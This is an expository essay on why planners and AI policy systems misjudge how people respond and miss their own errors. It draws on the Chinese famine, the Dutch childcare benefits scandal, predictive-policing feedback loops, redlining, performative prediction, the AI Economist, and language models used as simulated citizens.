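This argument is most persuasive for a planner that ignores people's reactions, but a planner can be trained to expect them. Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight tested a simple version of this in Kenya, where they paid people according to how they used their phones. They estimated how hard each kind of phone use was to change, then designed rules that relied less on what was easy to fake. These rules classified people more accurately than ordinary machine learning once people had a reason to manipulate their data.

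Anticipating reactions seems to lead to an endless regress. If residents know that the planner has predicted their response, they may respond differently. The planner can predict that too, but residents can then adjust to the new prediction, and so on.

The usual reply is that the planner needs only a prediction that remains true after people react to it. Suppose a city forecasts that x% of families will leave a district, and the forecast worries people, so that (10 + x/2)% leave. A forecast of 10% leads 15% to leave, and a forecast of 15% leads 17.5% to leave. But if the city forecasts 20%, exactly 20% leave, so the city doesn't need to revise the forecast. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that such a forecast exists under fairly general conditions, provided that small changes in the forecast don't cause sudden jumps in behaviour.

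Sometimes behaviour does jump. If an agency announces that it will inspect one of two districts for fraud, everyone planning a fraud will choose the other. Whichever district it names becomes the wrong one to inspect, but the agency can toss a coin to choose instead. Knowing this method doesn't help anyone avoid the inspectors, so the regress stops in this case too.

The reply therefore refutes the claim that prediction is impossible, but it doesn't show that the plan will succeed. A city that wanted only 10% of families to leave can now predict perfectly that it will miss that target. Riverside is stable with five minority households and also stable after all the original residents have gone. Trivedi and colleagues emphasize that some stable outcomes can be much better for people than others, and that a powerful system may push a society from one to another. *Strong Spatial Spillovers Determine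 Neighborhood Shape and Neighborhood Change* (Aliprantis and Lin, 2026) also finds, in a model of how people sort by income, that neighbourhoods can resist small changes and then shift rapidly.

To keep Riverside mixed, the planner would have to know roughly where the danger begins, which depends on limits it can't see. A capable AI system could estimate these limits from house sales, past moves and interviews, probably much more accurately than a survey of average attitudes could. But it would have to keep updating its estimates as people's alternatives changed. Frequent policy changes could make this harder. Trivedi and colleagues note that AI systems can change policy in days, while people and institutions may take months or years to adapt. A planner that revised its policy every week might never see the full response to any version of it.

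A planner can also restrict people's responses so that it has less to predict. Singapore's ethnic quotas do this regardless of residents' limits. In the 1970s and 1980s, the managers of Starrett City, a large housing complex in Brooklyn, also used quotas to keep it about two-thirds white because they feared that white tenants would otherwise leave. The complex stayed mixed, but Black applicants had to wait much longer for a flat, and in 1988 a federal appeals court ruled that the quotas were illegal discrimination.

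## Why planners fail to notice their errors

A planner that misjudges how people will respond can correct its plan if it finds out what happened. But the news may come too late, or officials may suppress it. The planner's own actions may also produce misleading data that makes a bad plan seem to work. Faster measurement would shorten the delay, but it wouldn't help a government whose officials are afraid to report bad news, or a police force that records crime only where it already patrols.

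### Results that arrive too late

Some of the harm from American slum clearance was visible early. In 1964 the economist Martin Anderson argued that urban renewal had demolished far more homes than it had built. Thursz published a study of displaced Washington families in 1966, and in 1970 Congress guaranteed displaced people uniform payments and help with moving. The wider effects took much longer to measure. Collins and Shester published estimates of the effect on city incomes in 2011, 37 years after new funding ended. LaVoice published estimates for the cleared neighbourhoods in 2019, 70 years after the Housing Act.

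Delay is harmful because planners keep acting while they wait for results. American cities began about 84 renewal projects a year on average. At that rate, if a project takes ten years and a follow-up study of its residents takes another five, cities will begin about 1,260 projects before learning how the first one turned out.

An AI planner could analyse the results faster, but it would still have to wait for them. If it also designed projects ten times as quickly, it would start ten times as many before the first result arrived.

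### False harvest reports in China

In 1958 Mao Zedong's government launched the Great Leap Forward, which merged farms into large communes and set extremely high targets for grain and steel. Officials competed to report record harvests. The government announced a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, but the true figure was about 200 million. Output then fell for two years.

Local leaders staged harvests for visiting inspectors, and Mao at first dismissed reports of famine as exaggeration or sabotage, according to SOFREP, a military news site. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the policy in 1959, Mao removed him and began a campaign against others who shared Peng's doubts. After that, officials who reported poor harvests took a serious risk.

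Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, put rural deaths at between 16.5 and 45 million. They found that rural areas kept enough food on average to avoid a severe famine, and that during the famine more people died in regions that produced more food per person. They attribute these facts, which false reports alone don't explain, to the way the state collected grain. It took a larger share from more productive regions and could not adjust the amount to the actual harvest.

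A hypothetical example with two counties of equal population shows how this could happen. The state plans to leave everyone 220 kg of grain, but the harvest is 20% smaller than it expected.

| Grain per person | County A | County B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 400 kg | 250 kg |
| Quota owed to the state | 180 kg | 30 kg |
| Actual harvest | 320 kg | 200 kg |
| Left after the quota | 140 kg | 170 kg |

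If a person needs 150 kg to survive, people in County A starve on 140 kg, even though their county grew more food and the average of 155 kg is enough. This can happen without anyone lying, but if County A's officials had claimed to expect 450 kg, the state would have taken another 50 kg and left only 90 kg.

The famine therefore involved both delay and suppression. A state that learned the true harvest in time and was willing to change its quotas could have left 155 kg in each county without collecting less grain. China reduced its grain collections and began importing grain in 1960 and 1961, after millions had died.

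The economist Amartya Sen argued that democracies with a free press avoid famines because their governments can't ignore reports of hunger. But elections and newspapers may not protect a scattered minority from less visible harm.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2005 the Dutch tax office paid parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. The office could demand a whole year's allowance back if parents had not paid their full share of the cost or had made an administrative error, such as leaving out a signature. A family that received €9,000 and failed to pay €200 of its own share could owe the full €9,000. The cabinet had rejected a hardship clause for the law because it thought an office paying so many benefits should run like a machine.

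When investigators suspected a childcare agency of fraud, the Dutch tax office often stopped the allowances of all the parents who used it. Officials said 80% of these parents were in the wrong and 20% in the right, but a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives found no figures to support that ratio. The committee's report, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), records how the office responded to years of warnings.

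| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | The government's lawyer advises that smaller repayments are possible | The tax office chooses full repayment |
| 2013–14 | Parents write to the social affairs minister about their debts | Full repayment continues |
| 2014 | Tax officials propose reclaiming only the unpaid share | Officials at the social affairs ministry oppose the change |
| March 2017 | A legal specialist in the tax office recommends compensating one group of parents | Managers reject the advice and don't tell the minister responsible |
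| August 2017 | The National Ombudsman criticizes the treatment of 232 families | Ministers treat it as an isolated case |

The Ombudsman had been publishing warnings since 2010, as NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023) reports. A month after the August 2017 report, government minister Eric Wiebes told parliament there was no evidence that parents had suffered unnecessarily, an answer he later called idiotic.

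Courts did not correct the error either. The tax office took cases to court to get its strict reading of the law confirmed, and the highest administrative court upheld that reading until October 2019. In 2012 a minister wanted to let some parents pay only their missing share, but officials told him that a new ruling, which confirmed the office's own reading, left no legal alternative to full repayment.

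The office also had a financial reason not to look for mistakes. In 2013 it received €25 million for extra checks, on the condition that it recoup this amount every year by reducing wrongly awarded benefits. A wrongful demand for repayment would count towards such a target as much as a justified one, unless someone overturned it.

Between 2012 and 2019, the office judged 25,000 to 35,000 people guilty of malice or gross negligence, which barred them from repayment plans based on what they could afford. A later check of a random sample found that 94% of these judgements were unjustified by the standards of 2020. That figure includes cases where the office had failed to record or explain its reasons, so it doesn't mean that 94% of the people were innocent.

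Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that social workers removed more than 1,600 children from families caught up in the scandal. Some of these families may have had other problems, so the figure does not measure how many removals the debts caused.

An AI system that read all the letters, objections and court cases together might have revealed the pattern much sooner. Ministers mostly heard about individual cases, and the regular progress reports they received covered totals and targets. But better analysis would not have changed the incentives of the tax office's managers, who rejected a direct recommendation to compensate parents, much as Australian officials went ahead with Robodebt despite legal advice against it.

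In the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), a second parliamentary committee blamed all three branches of government and warned that the underlying patterns remained. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation and the government had recognized 43,753 as victims, with an average award of about €40,400.

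The compensation scheme may have repeated the original failure in the opposite direction. The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents were not victims. According to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), these parents received money because the tax office had supposedly stopped their allowances without sending a letter. Officials warned that records showed many of the letters had been sent, and government auditors later confirmed the records were accurate. NRC's sources said ministers had blocked officials from using the records for fear of seeming to mistreat parents again.

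The ministry did not deny this outright, but said nobody could establish the number without reassessing every file. NRC relied on seven sources and internal documents, so the figure of 20,000 could change. If it is roughly right, the government ignored evidence that parents were innocent, and later evidence that some had not been harmed.

### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Even honest officials with timely data can mislead themselves if the plan determines where they look. Suppose two districts, North and South, have equal crime, but the police start with 11 recorded crimes in North and 10 in South. Every day they send their only patrol to the district with more recorded crimes. The patrol records one crime wherever it goes, and nobody records crime anywhere else.

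| Day | Records in North | Records in South | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 11 | 10 | 52% |
| 10 | 21 | 10 | 68% |
| 100 | 111 | 10 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 1,011 | 10 | 99% |

The gap grows by one record a day without limit. A forecast that all of the next day's recorded crime will be in North is correct every day, even though half of the crime happens in South.

A less extreme rule would send the patrol to a district chosen at random, with each district's chance proportional to its records. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) showed in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that if crime is equal, each district's share of the records settles at a level determined by chance. If the districts start with 11 and 10 records, North's long-run share will be between about 42% and 63% roughly two times in three. The police never learn that the districts have equal crime, but neither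 district ends up with all the patrols.

If crime rates differ even slightly, the same rule eventually sends every patrol to the district with more crime. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would send 52% of them to the second district, but in the model that district's share approaches 100%.

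The two districts' records can take an extremely long time to diverge. On the model's average path, if the districts start with equal records, the quieter district's records must grow about a thousandfold before the other district has twice as many. Records can diverge much faster in a system that discards old ones, because recent patrols account for more of its data.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed in 2016 how badly records can misrepresent crime. They compared drug crime records from Oakland, California, with estimates of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey. In the data from this study that Ensign and colleagues later used, one area had 609 recorded incidents and another had seven, although estimated daily drug use was only about 1.6 times higher in the first.

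Lum and Isaac then ran the records through the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police departments. The algorithm would have sent officers disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods. When Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, its predictions of crime in the same places became more confident.

PredPol objected that it left drug crimes out of its forecasts because police can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. The Markup (2021) points out that the study used no forecasts that police had received, and that independent reviews were few because companies had not released their data.

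A randomized trial in Los Angeles compared days when officers followed the algorithm's map with days when they followed a human analyst's, and found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests. However, two of the researchers had helped found PredPol. The trial also could not detect a bias that the algorithm and the analysts shared. The simulations show that the loop is possible, but not how often it has happened.

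Residents' crime reports can weaken the feedback loop because they don't depend on where patrols go. Ensign and colleagues modeled two areas of Oakland, where estimates of drug use implied that the area with more drug use should get 56.7% of the patrols. When their model used only crimes that patrols had found, it eventually sent every patrol to that area. When residents' reports count equally, their formula gives that area about 60%. But this assumes that residents report crime equally well everywhere, which Ensign and colleagues doubt.

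They also propose a correction that gives less weight to records from heavily patrolled areas. Suppose North gets 90 patrols and South gets 10, and each patrol finds one crime. The police keep a random 10% of North's records and 90% of South's, which leaves nine from each. In simulations, this brought the forecasts close to the correct ratio. The correction can't work if South gets no patrols, because there would be no records from South to keep.

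### Whether redlining maps caused decline

A forecast of neighbourhood decline could come true because lenders act on it. In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a federal agency, graded neighbourhoods in more than 200 American cities by lending risk and coloured the lowest grade red on its maps. If banks then refused loans in red areas, owners could not repair or sell their homes, and the areas would deteriorate. The historian Kenneth Jackson argued that the maps helped spread such refusals, known as redlining.

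The economists Daniel Aaronson, Daniel Hartley and Bhashkar Mazumder provide the best evidence that the maps did harm. They compared homes on either side of a red boundary. Conditions on the two sides often differed before anyone drew the map, so they also examined similar boundaries that the agency could have drawn but didn't. The red side of the real boundaries had lower home ownership and house values for decades afterwards, and segregation rose. Comparing cities just above and below 40,000 people, the population above which the agency made maps, gave broadly similar results.

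Other research suggests that the maps mainly recorded existing disadvantage. Fishback, LaVoice and two colleagues found that racial bias in drawing the maps could explain at most 4 to 20% of the concentration of Black households in red areas. Most already lived in poor neighbourhoods because of earlier discrimination. The grades could still have had an effect later.

Fishback and another group of economists raised a more serious objection. The agency had made most of its loans before it drew the maps, and many were in areas it later coloured red. The Federal Housing Administration, which insured private mortgages, was already avoiding such areas and had its own ways of judging them. The damage that Aaronson and his colleagues found at the boundaries may therefore partly reflect other agencies' decisions. The comparison of cities by size is harder to explain this way, but it covers only smaller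 places.

The evidence that refusing credit harmed neighbourhoods is therefore stronger than the evidence that these maps did. Neighbourhoods that were refused credit did not always decline, as Boston's North End showed. But where a red area did decline, that doesn't prove its original grade was right, because the lack of credit may have contributed.

### When a model settles on a bad answer

Redlining is an example of performative prediction, in which a forecast changes the outcome it predicts. Juan Perdomo and three co-authors set out a general theory in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that people produce while the model is in use. The function ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on a case z. Developers often respond to changing data by retraining:

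θ_{t+1} = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θ_t)} ℓ(z; θ)

Planners collect data while the current model is in use, then choose the settings that would have had the lowest average error on those data. They put the new model into use and repeat the process. The model is stable when retraining no longer changes it.

Suppose a bank charges more interest to borrowers it thinks will default, which makes them more likely to default. If the bank forecasts a default rate of x, the actual rate is 0.2 + 0.45x. A forecast of zero leads to a default rate of 20%. The bank retrains and forecasts 20%, which leads to a rate of 29%. Forecasting 29% then leads to about 33%. The forecast settles at about 36.4%, where it matches the actual rate.

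Perdomo and his co-authors proved that retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity, ε, is the most the data can shift when the settings change by one unit. γ is the minimum for how sharply the error curves upwards around its lowest point, and β is the maximum for how quickly the slope of the error can change as the settings or the data change. If the bank measures error by squaring the difference between forecast and outcome, γ and β are equal, so ε must be less than 1. In this example, ε is 0.45.

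Retraining a model may never produce stable predictions if people react more strongly to them. Suppose that whenever an agency predicts fraud, it sends inspectors and the fraud stops. After retraining, it predicts no fraud and withdraws the inspectors, and the fraud returns. The forecasts alternate forever between 1 (fraud) and 0 (no fraud), as in an example from Perdomo and his co-authors.

Even a stable model can be a bad one. The bank's forecast of 36.4% looks perfect because it matches the default rate. But if the bank had kept forecasting zero, only 20% of borrowers would have defaulted. The average squared error would also have been 0.20 instead of 0.23, because individual outcomes vary less when there are fewer defaults. Retraining misses this option because it treats the latest data as fixed, ignoring how a different forecast would have changed them. Forecasting zero might still lose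 the bank money by leading it to charge too little interest, so neither measure of error is enough to identify the best policy.

Later research has mostly extended the conditions under which retraining settles. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) measures how data respond to a model's predictions rather than to its internal settings, which makes the theory more useful for modern AI. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) shows that retraining on data from the last two versions of a model can work where retraining on only the latest data might not. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) develops margins of error for repeatedly retrained models and considers how to combine a small set of carefully checked cases with plentiful unchecked data.

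*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the original guarantee no longer holds if any of its assumptions fails. None of these extensions guarantees that the settled model will be good for the people it describes. A planner satisfied with accurate forecasts could therefore end up in the same position as the bank.

### Systems that learn from one another's labels

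AI systems can mislead one another even if each uses data collected by a different agency. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a hypothetical welfare state in which AI systems assess claims and share the results. One system wrongly labels a claimant "high risk". The tax and employment systems receive the label without the evidence behind it and treat it as fact. If they were trained on similar data, their own assessments are likely to agree, and each agency takes the others' agreement as confirmation.

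Suppose 5% of claimants commit fraud, and a system flags 80% of them along with 10% of honest claimants. A person it flags has about a 30% chance of having committed fraud. If three such systems make independent mistakes and all flag the same person, the chance rises to about 96%. But if the second and third systems copy the first, it remains about 30%. An official who doesn't know where the three flags came from could then be almost certain that a person committed fraud when that person is probably innocent.

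Darius and colleagues know of no welfare system that uses interacting AI agents in this way yet, so they are warning about what could happen. Something similar has already happened with simpler systems in the Netherlands. Once the tax office had accused people of malice or gross negligence, other organizations also treated them as fraudsters, and those accused could be refused help with their debts.

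The people affected may then change their behaviour in ways that hide the error. In Darius and colleagues' scenario, claimants who face constant checks stop applying for benefits. The system treats the fall in applications as a fall in need, and the government cuts the budget for people who still need help.

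## AI systems that design policy in simulated societies

Planners usually learn from mistakes that affected real people, often years later. In a simulated society, an AI system could test a million tax schedules before a government adopts one. Researchers have been building such systems since 2020, at first for tiny economies. Whether the resulting policies would work in a real country depends on what the simulated people lack, what the AI system's objective leaves out, and whether anyone would notice a mistake after a government adopted the policy.

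### The AI Economist

Researchers at the software company Salesforce released the first version of the AI Economist in 2020. The system is now dated, but later work still builds on its design. Its simulated workers are small neural networks that can't read or hold a conversation. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) describes a world in which four or ten workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade and build houses. A house takes one unit of wood and one of stone, and earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on skill. Every action takes effort.

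Each run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner chooses a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules. At the end of the year, it divides the revenue equally among the workers.

The researchers did not tell the workers how to behave. The workers learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a system repeats the actions that bring it more reward. Each worker tries to increase

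u = (C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L

Here C is the number of coins the worker has, L is the worker's total effort so far, and η sets how quickly extra coins become less valuable to the worker. Workers with little building skill learned to gather and sell materials, while the most skilled learned to buy materials and build.

The planner learns by trial and error too, so the training has two levels:

1. The planner sets tax rates, and the workers live through ten tax years.
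2. The workers change their behaviour to do better under those rates.
3. The planner changes the rates to get a higher score, given how the workers now behave.
4. The cycle repeats.

Training the workers and the planner together is unstable because each must adapt as the other changes. Workers who have not yet learned to earn much may stop working if high taxes make it pointless, which leads the planner to the wrong conclusion about its rates. The researchers therefore phased in the penalty for effort first and taxes later. They also began with almost random tax rates so that the workers experienced many different schedules. The planner began to optimize only after about 30 million steps, and its score did not improve when it started too early.

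### What the score rewards

In one version of the experiment, the planner's score was equality multiplied by productivity:

score = eq × prod

prod = Σ C_i

eq = 1 − (N/(N − 1)) × Σ_i Σ_j |C_i − C_j| / (2N Σ C_i)

N is the number of workers. The fraction after the multiplication sign is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. Equality is 1 when everyone has the same number of coins and 0 when one worker has them all. If four workers have 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins, productivity is 100, the Gini index is 0.25 and equality is two-thirds, so the score is 66.7. Four workers with 16.7 coins each would get the same score.

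The formula looks like an even compromise, but multiplying it out shows a stronger preference:

score = (2/(N − 1)) × Σ min(C_i, C_j), summed over all pairs of workers

The score, equality times productivity, depends only on what the poorer member of every possible pair of workers has. With four workers, an extra coin for the poorest adds 2 to the score, one for the second-poorest adds 1.33, and one for the third-poorest adds 0.67. An extra coin for the richest adds nothing, because the fall in equality exactly cancels the rise in productivity. Some people would support these weights, but they could easily read "equality times productivity" without realizing that it implies them.

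Effort is missing from this score altogether. A tax schedule that made everyone work twice as hard for 10% more coins would score 10% higher. The researchers also tried a second score, a weighted sum of the workers' utilities, which does count effort:

score = Σ ω_i u_i, with ω_i proportional to 1/C_i

This is a social welfare function that gives more weight to workers with fewer coins.

### Gains over other tax systems

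The researchers compared the learned taxes with no taxes, a version of the 2018 US federal income tax, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The Saez formula calculates the best rates from the distribution of incomes and from elasticity, which is how strongly people's incomes respond to tax rates. In a simple economy where 100 workers each made one decision, the AI planner arrived at nearly the same rates as the formula, which was a useful check because the formula is known to be right in that setting.

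In the four-worker trading economy, the AI planner beat the Saez formula by more than 12% on equality times productivity and more than 8% on the weighted sum. With ten workers the gains were 8.6% and 2%. The formula did worse because it assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else. Only the most skilled builder earned enough to pay the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, but when that rate went up, the builder bought less wood and stone, prices fell, and the two least skilled workers lost income.

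The learned tax schedules were odd. In the four-worker economy, rates were highest on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and lowest in the brackets on either side. Zheng and colleagues write that the economies are too complex for the schedules to be explained intuitively. A government that adopted one would have trouble defending it to taxpayers in the middle brackets, who would also have trouble finding a mistake in it.

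### How simulated workers gamed the taxes

High earners learned to shift income between years so that more of it fell into low-rate brackets. Suppose the first 40 coins a year are tax-free, the rate is 50% on income from 40 to 160 coins, and only 10% above that. A worker earns 300 coins over two years:

| | Tax in year 1 | Tax in year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 150 each year | 55 | 55 | 110 |
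| Earns nothing, then 300 | 0 | 74 | 74 |

Bunching the income saves the worker 36 coins. If the 10% and 50% rates were swapped, bunching would cost 60 coins more than earning steadily. Consistent with this, the researchers saw no such gaming under the US schedule, where rates rise with income.

The gaming cost the AI planner some revenue, but it still collected more than the other tax systems. Zheng and colleagues say their method escapes the Lucas critique because the workers adapt to each policy. This is an advance over planners who treat past behaviour as fixed, but the claim holds only for the simulated workers, since real people would adapt in more ways than the simulation allows.

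### What the simulation left out

The workers can gather, trade, build and move around the grid, but they can't hide income, hire one another, emigrate, retire or vote. They all share one neural network and one formula for what they want, so they differ in skill and circumstances but not in how much they value free time. The researchers chose skills that roughly reproduced the shape of the US income distribution, but the simulation is otherwise not based on real-world data. They state that its conclusions are not meant for the real world.

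The population is also fixed, so the planner can't raise its score by driving out the poor, as a real city might. A good result in the simulation therefore doesn't show that optimizing the same score would be safe in a real city.

Correcting mistakes would be far harder after deployment. Training used about a billion samples, or millions of simulated tax years, whereas a government gets one tax year at a time. The simulated planner also has exact data on every worker's coins and income. If real people responded in a way the simulated ones never had, officials would first have to establish that the problem came from the simulation and not from, for example, a recession. The planner would then need new data and retraining.

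Later versions filled some of the gaps. One sequel simulated the choice between protecting public health and jobs during the Covid-19 pandemic. In *Learning Solutions in Large Economic Networks using Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Curry, Trott and colleagues added firms and corporate taxes, and found taxes that scored 15% higher on social welfare than the alternatives they tried. But a bigger simulation is not necessarily more accurate. *Deep mechanism design* (2025), a review of the field by Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, cautions that such results are only as valid as the model is plausible and well fitted to data.

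### Training a rule to win votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried to avoid choosing a welfare formula by training an AI system to design a money-sharing rule that people would vote for (*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, 2022).

Four people played an online game for ten rounds. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received an equal amount, which was between 2 and 10 coins depending on the group. Players decided how much to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among them. The researchers first watched 756 people play under three standard rules:

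- *Equal shares.* Each coin a player puts in becomes 1.6 coins, but the player gets only 0.4 of them back. Players contributed less as the game went on.
- *To each their own.* Players get back 1.6 times what they put in. Contributions rose, but the initial inequality remained.
- *Shares by sacrifice.* Payouts depend on the fraction of their coins that players contribute. Poorer players soon gave more, but the richest player did not.

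An example illustrates the last result. If the richest player puts in 5 of 10 coins and the others each put in both of their coins, the fund grows from 11 to 17.6 coins. The richest player gets back 2.5 coins, losing half the contribution, while the others get about 5 each.

To find a better rule, the researchers trained neural networks to play and vote as the human players had. The AI system then searched for the rule that won the most votes from these virtual players. The researchers tested the winning rule on new people, added the results to their data and repeated the process.

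In the main test, 2,508 people played under the AI's rule and one of the standard rules, then voted on which to play again for money. The AI's rule won 66% of the votes against "equal shares", 61% against "to each their own", and 54.5% against "shares by sacrifice". When the richest player had five times as much as the others, it got only 47.4% against "shares by sacrifice", too close to 50% to show which rule players preferred. The AI's rule was a version of "shares by sacrifice", but it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. The researchers could draw the whole rule as a simple chart, which makes it much easier to question than the AI Economist's taxes.

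They also trained a rival rule on virtual players who cared only about their own winnings, much like the workers in the AI Economist. Among 736 new players, 57% preferred the rule trained on human behaviour. The rival favoured the three poorer players, who could outvote the richest, but the richest player soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. When all four players started with the same amount, the two rules did about equally well. The assumption of self-interest was therefore adequate under some conditions and badly wrong under others, and the simulation alone could not have shown which conditions were which.

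### How a vote differs from a formula

Whoever writes a formula must decide in advance what counts, but voters can judge a rule by anything they notice, including whether it lets others take advantage of them. The DeepMind researchers did not have to decide how much players disliked free riders, because the votes reflected it.

But a vote records only which option a person prefers, not how strongly. Suppose a rule gives three people an extra coin each and costs the fourth person 10. The rule would win by three votes to one, although the group would lose 7 coins overall. A planner that added up coins would reject it. In the game, the richest player had some protection because the others needed that player's contributions. Residents of Washington's Area B had no such protection, because the city could take the land whether or not they agreed.

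The vote also works best under the experiment's conditions, where every voter had tried both rules, the results arrived within ten rounds, and only the four people affected voted. A city can't both clear a district and leave it standing for residents to compare. The children who gained from moving out of Chicago's public housing also couldn't have voted on how the move would affect their earnings.

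Votes provide a way to correct mistakes. The AI system optimized the predicted votes of virtual players, which are only a proxy, but real people then voted and could have rejected the rule. A real government would have the same safeguard only if citizens could still vote to replace the rule after living under it.

### Language models in place of citizens

Researchers now often use language models as the simulated people. They can describe a person's age, job, income and opinions in ordinary language, then ask the model how that person would respond to a policy. This lets them simulate reactions that are hard to express as a formula. *Simulating Tenant Responses to Energy Policy Interventions with Transaction-Cost-Aware LLM Agent* (2026), for example, uses language models as tenants and accounts for transaction costs, the time and trouble a change involves.

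Running such experiments is also becoming easier. *AgentEconomist* (2026) presents a system that turns an economic idea into a hypothesis, then designs and runs a simulation to test it. One suggested task for its user study is to work out how a universal basic income would affect work and spending. A system like this could soon give a minister a precise answer to almost any question, but checking the answer would take much longer.

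The best-known problem is that simulated people are too alike. In 2024 the political scientist James Bisbee and colleagues found that language models could match the average answers in human surveys, but the models' answers varied too little. Rewording the prompt also changed the results, and the relationships between answers differed from those in human data.

Too little variety among simulated residents can make a forecast wrong even when the average is right. The hypothetical district of Hilltop tipped after five arrivals because its residents' limits ranged from 0 to 50%. A simulation that gave them limits between 20 and 30% would have the correct average but would predict that nobody leaves.

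Models do better when they are given more information about the people they represent. Joon Sung Park and colleagues built simulated versions of 1,052 real people from long interviews. On a standard social survey, the simulations predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. For example, if people repeated 80% of their answers, the simulations would get 68% right. But much of the information that models would otherwise lack had to be collected in the interviews, which took about two hours per person.

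A simulation can reproduce a group's overall behaviour while misrepresenting the individuals in it. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) tested language models in repeated games where each player must choose between cooperating with neighbours and exploiting them. It reports a "macro-micro dissociation", in which group-level similarity to humans does not carry over to individuals. This might not matter to a planner who only wants to forecast the overall level of cooperation, but a policy usually changes the situation of particular people, and the forecast then depends on how those people decide.

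*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect such failures. AI systems and people may behave alike while reaching their decisions in different ways. The difference would be invisible under familiar policies but would show up when a policy changed something that matters to only one of them.

The right test for a planner is therefore whether simulated people respond to a policy as real people do. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists ways researchers have checked their simulations. One study compared simulated consumer confidence with monthly averages from a long-running University of Michigan survey. Others compared the effect of an intervention, such as a differently worded message, on simulated and real people. The second kind of check is much more informative about policy. Suppose 60% of both real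 and simulated residents support a recycling scheme, and a new charge cuts real support to 40% but simulated support only to 55%. The simulation would pass the first kind of check, but a council relying on it would overestimate support for the scheme once the charge was added.

Two other papers call for stricter standards. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) notes that simulations can produce plausible large-scale patterns, such as polarization, but argues that researchers must still test systematically for failures before relying on artificial populations. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) demands robustness audits, which might involve repeating a simulation with reworded prompts or another model to see whether the conclusion holds.

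Newer models may well vary more than those Bisbee tested. But greater capability will not necessarily make them better stand-ins for people, because developers train them to be helpful and polite. A model that always fills in a form correctly would be a poor guide to how many people will give up halfway through.

Language models can also play stakeholders instead of a whole population. RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes a process in which a model drafts a policy and virtual stakeholders evaluate it and suggest changes. The model accepts changes that better satisfy the requirements overall, and the stakeholders review the new draft. RAND tried this on a strategy to reduce violent crime and got a more detailed and evidence-based draft than by simply asking for one.

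The procedure can miss a group that nobody thought to include, and a rise in overall satisfaction can hide one stakeholder's loss. RAND considers the drafts suitable only for starting a discussion among people, who could catch both problems. Correcting a policy before it takes effect does much less harm than waiting to hear from the people it has hurt.

### DeepMind's assessment of 24 policies

In January 2026 DeepMind was advertising for a chief economist to study economies after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The job included simulating such economies, according to Business Today (2026). DeepMind has since published a paper, *Economic Policy for AGI*, that assesses 24 labour, welfare and tax policies using an automated method with multiple AI agents. Its scenarios range from mild disruption of the labour market to a theoretical economy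 with almost no human work.

The paper recommends phasing in policies centred on a negative income tax, with targeted industrial policy as support. Under a negative income tax, the government pays people whose income falls below a certain level. If the government guarantees $12,000 and withdraws 50 cents for each dollar earned, someone who earns $10,000 receives $7,000, and the payments stop at $24,000.

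*Economic Policy for AGI* calls this a "least regret" strategy. In decision theory, the regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have been. A hypothetical comparison, with made-up scores for each policy, shows how the idea works:

| | Mild disruption | Almost no human work | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Negative income tax | 6 | 7 | 4 |
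| Large basic income | 1 | 10 | 9 |

The negative income tax is not the best policy in any scenario here, but it always comes fairly close. A planner that minimizes the largest regret would choose it however likely each scenario is. If mild disruption had a 90% chance, retraining would score 9 on average and the negative income tax 6.1. Minimizing the largest regret is sensible when people can't agree on the probabilities, but anyone who thinks one scenario is much more likely than the others has good reason to reject the result.

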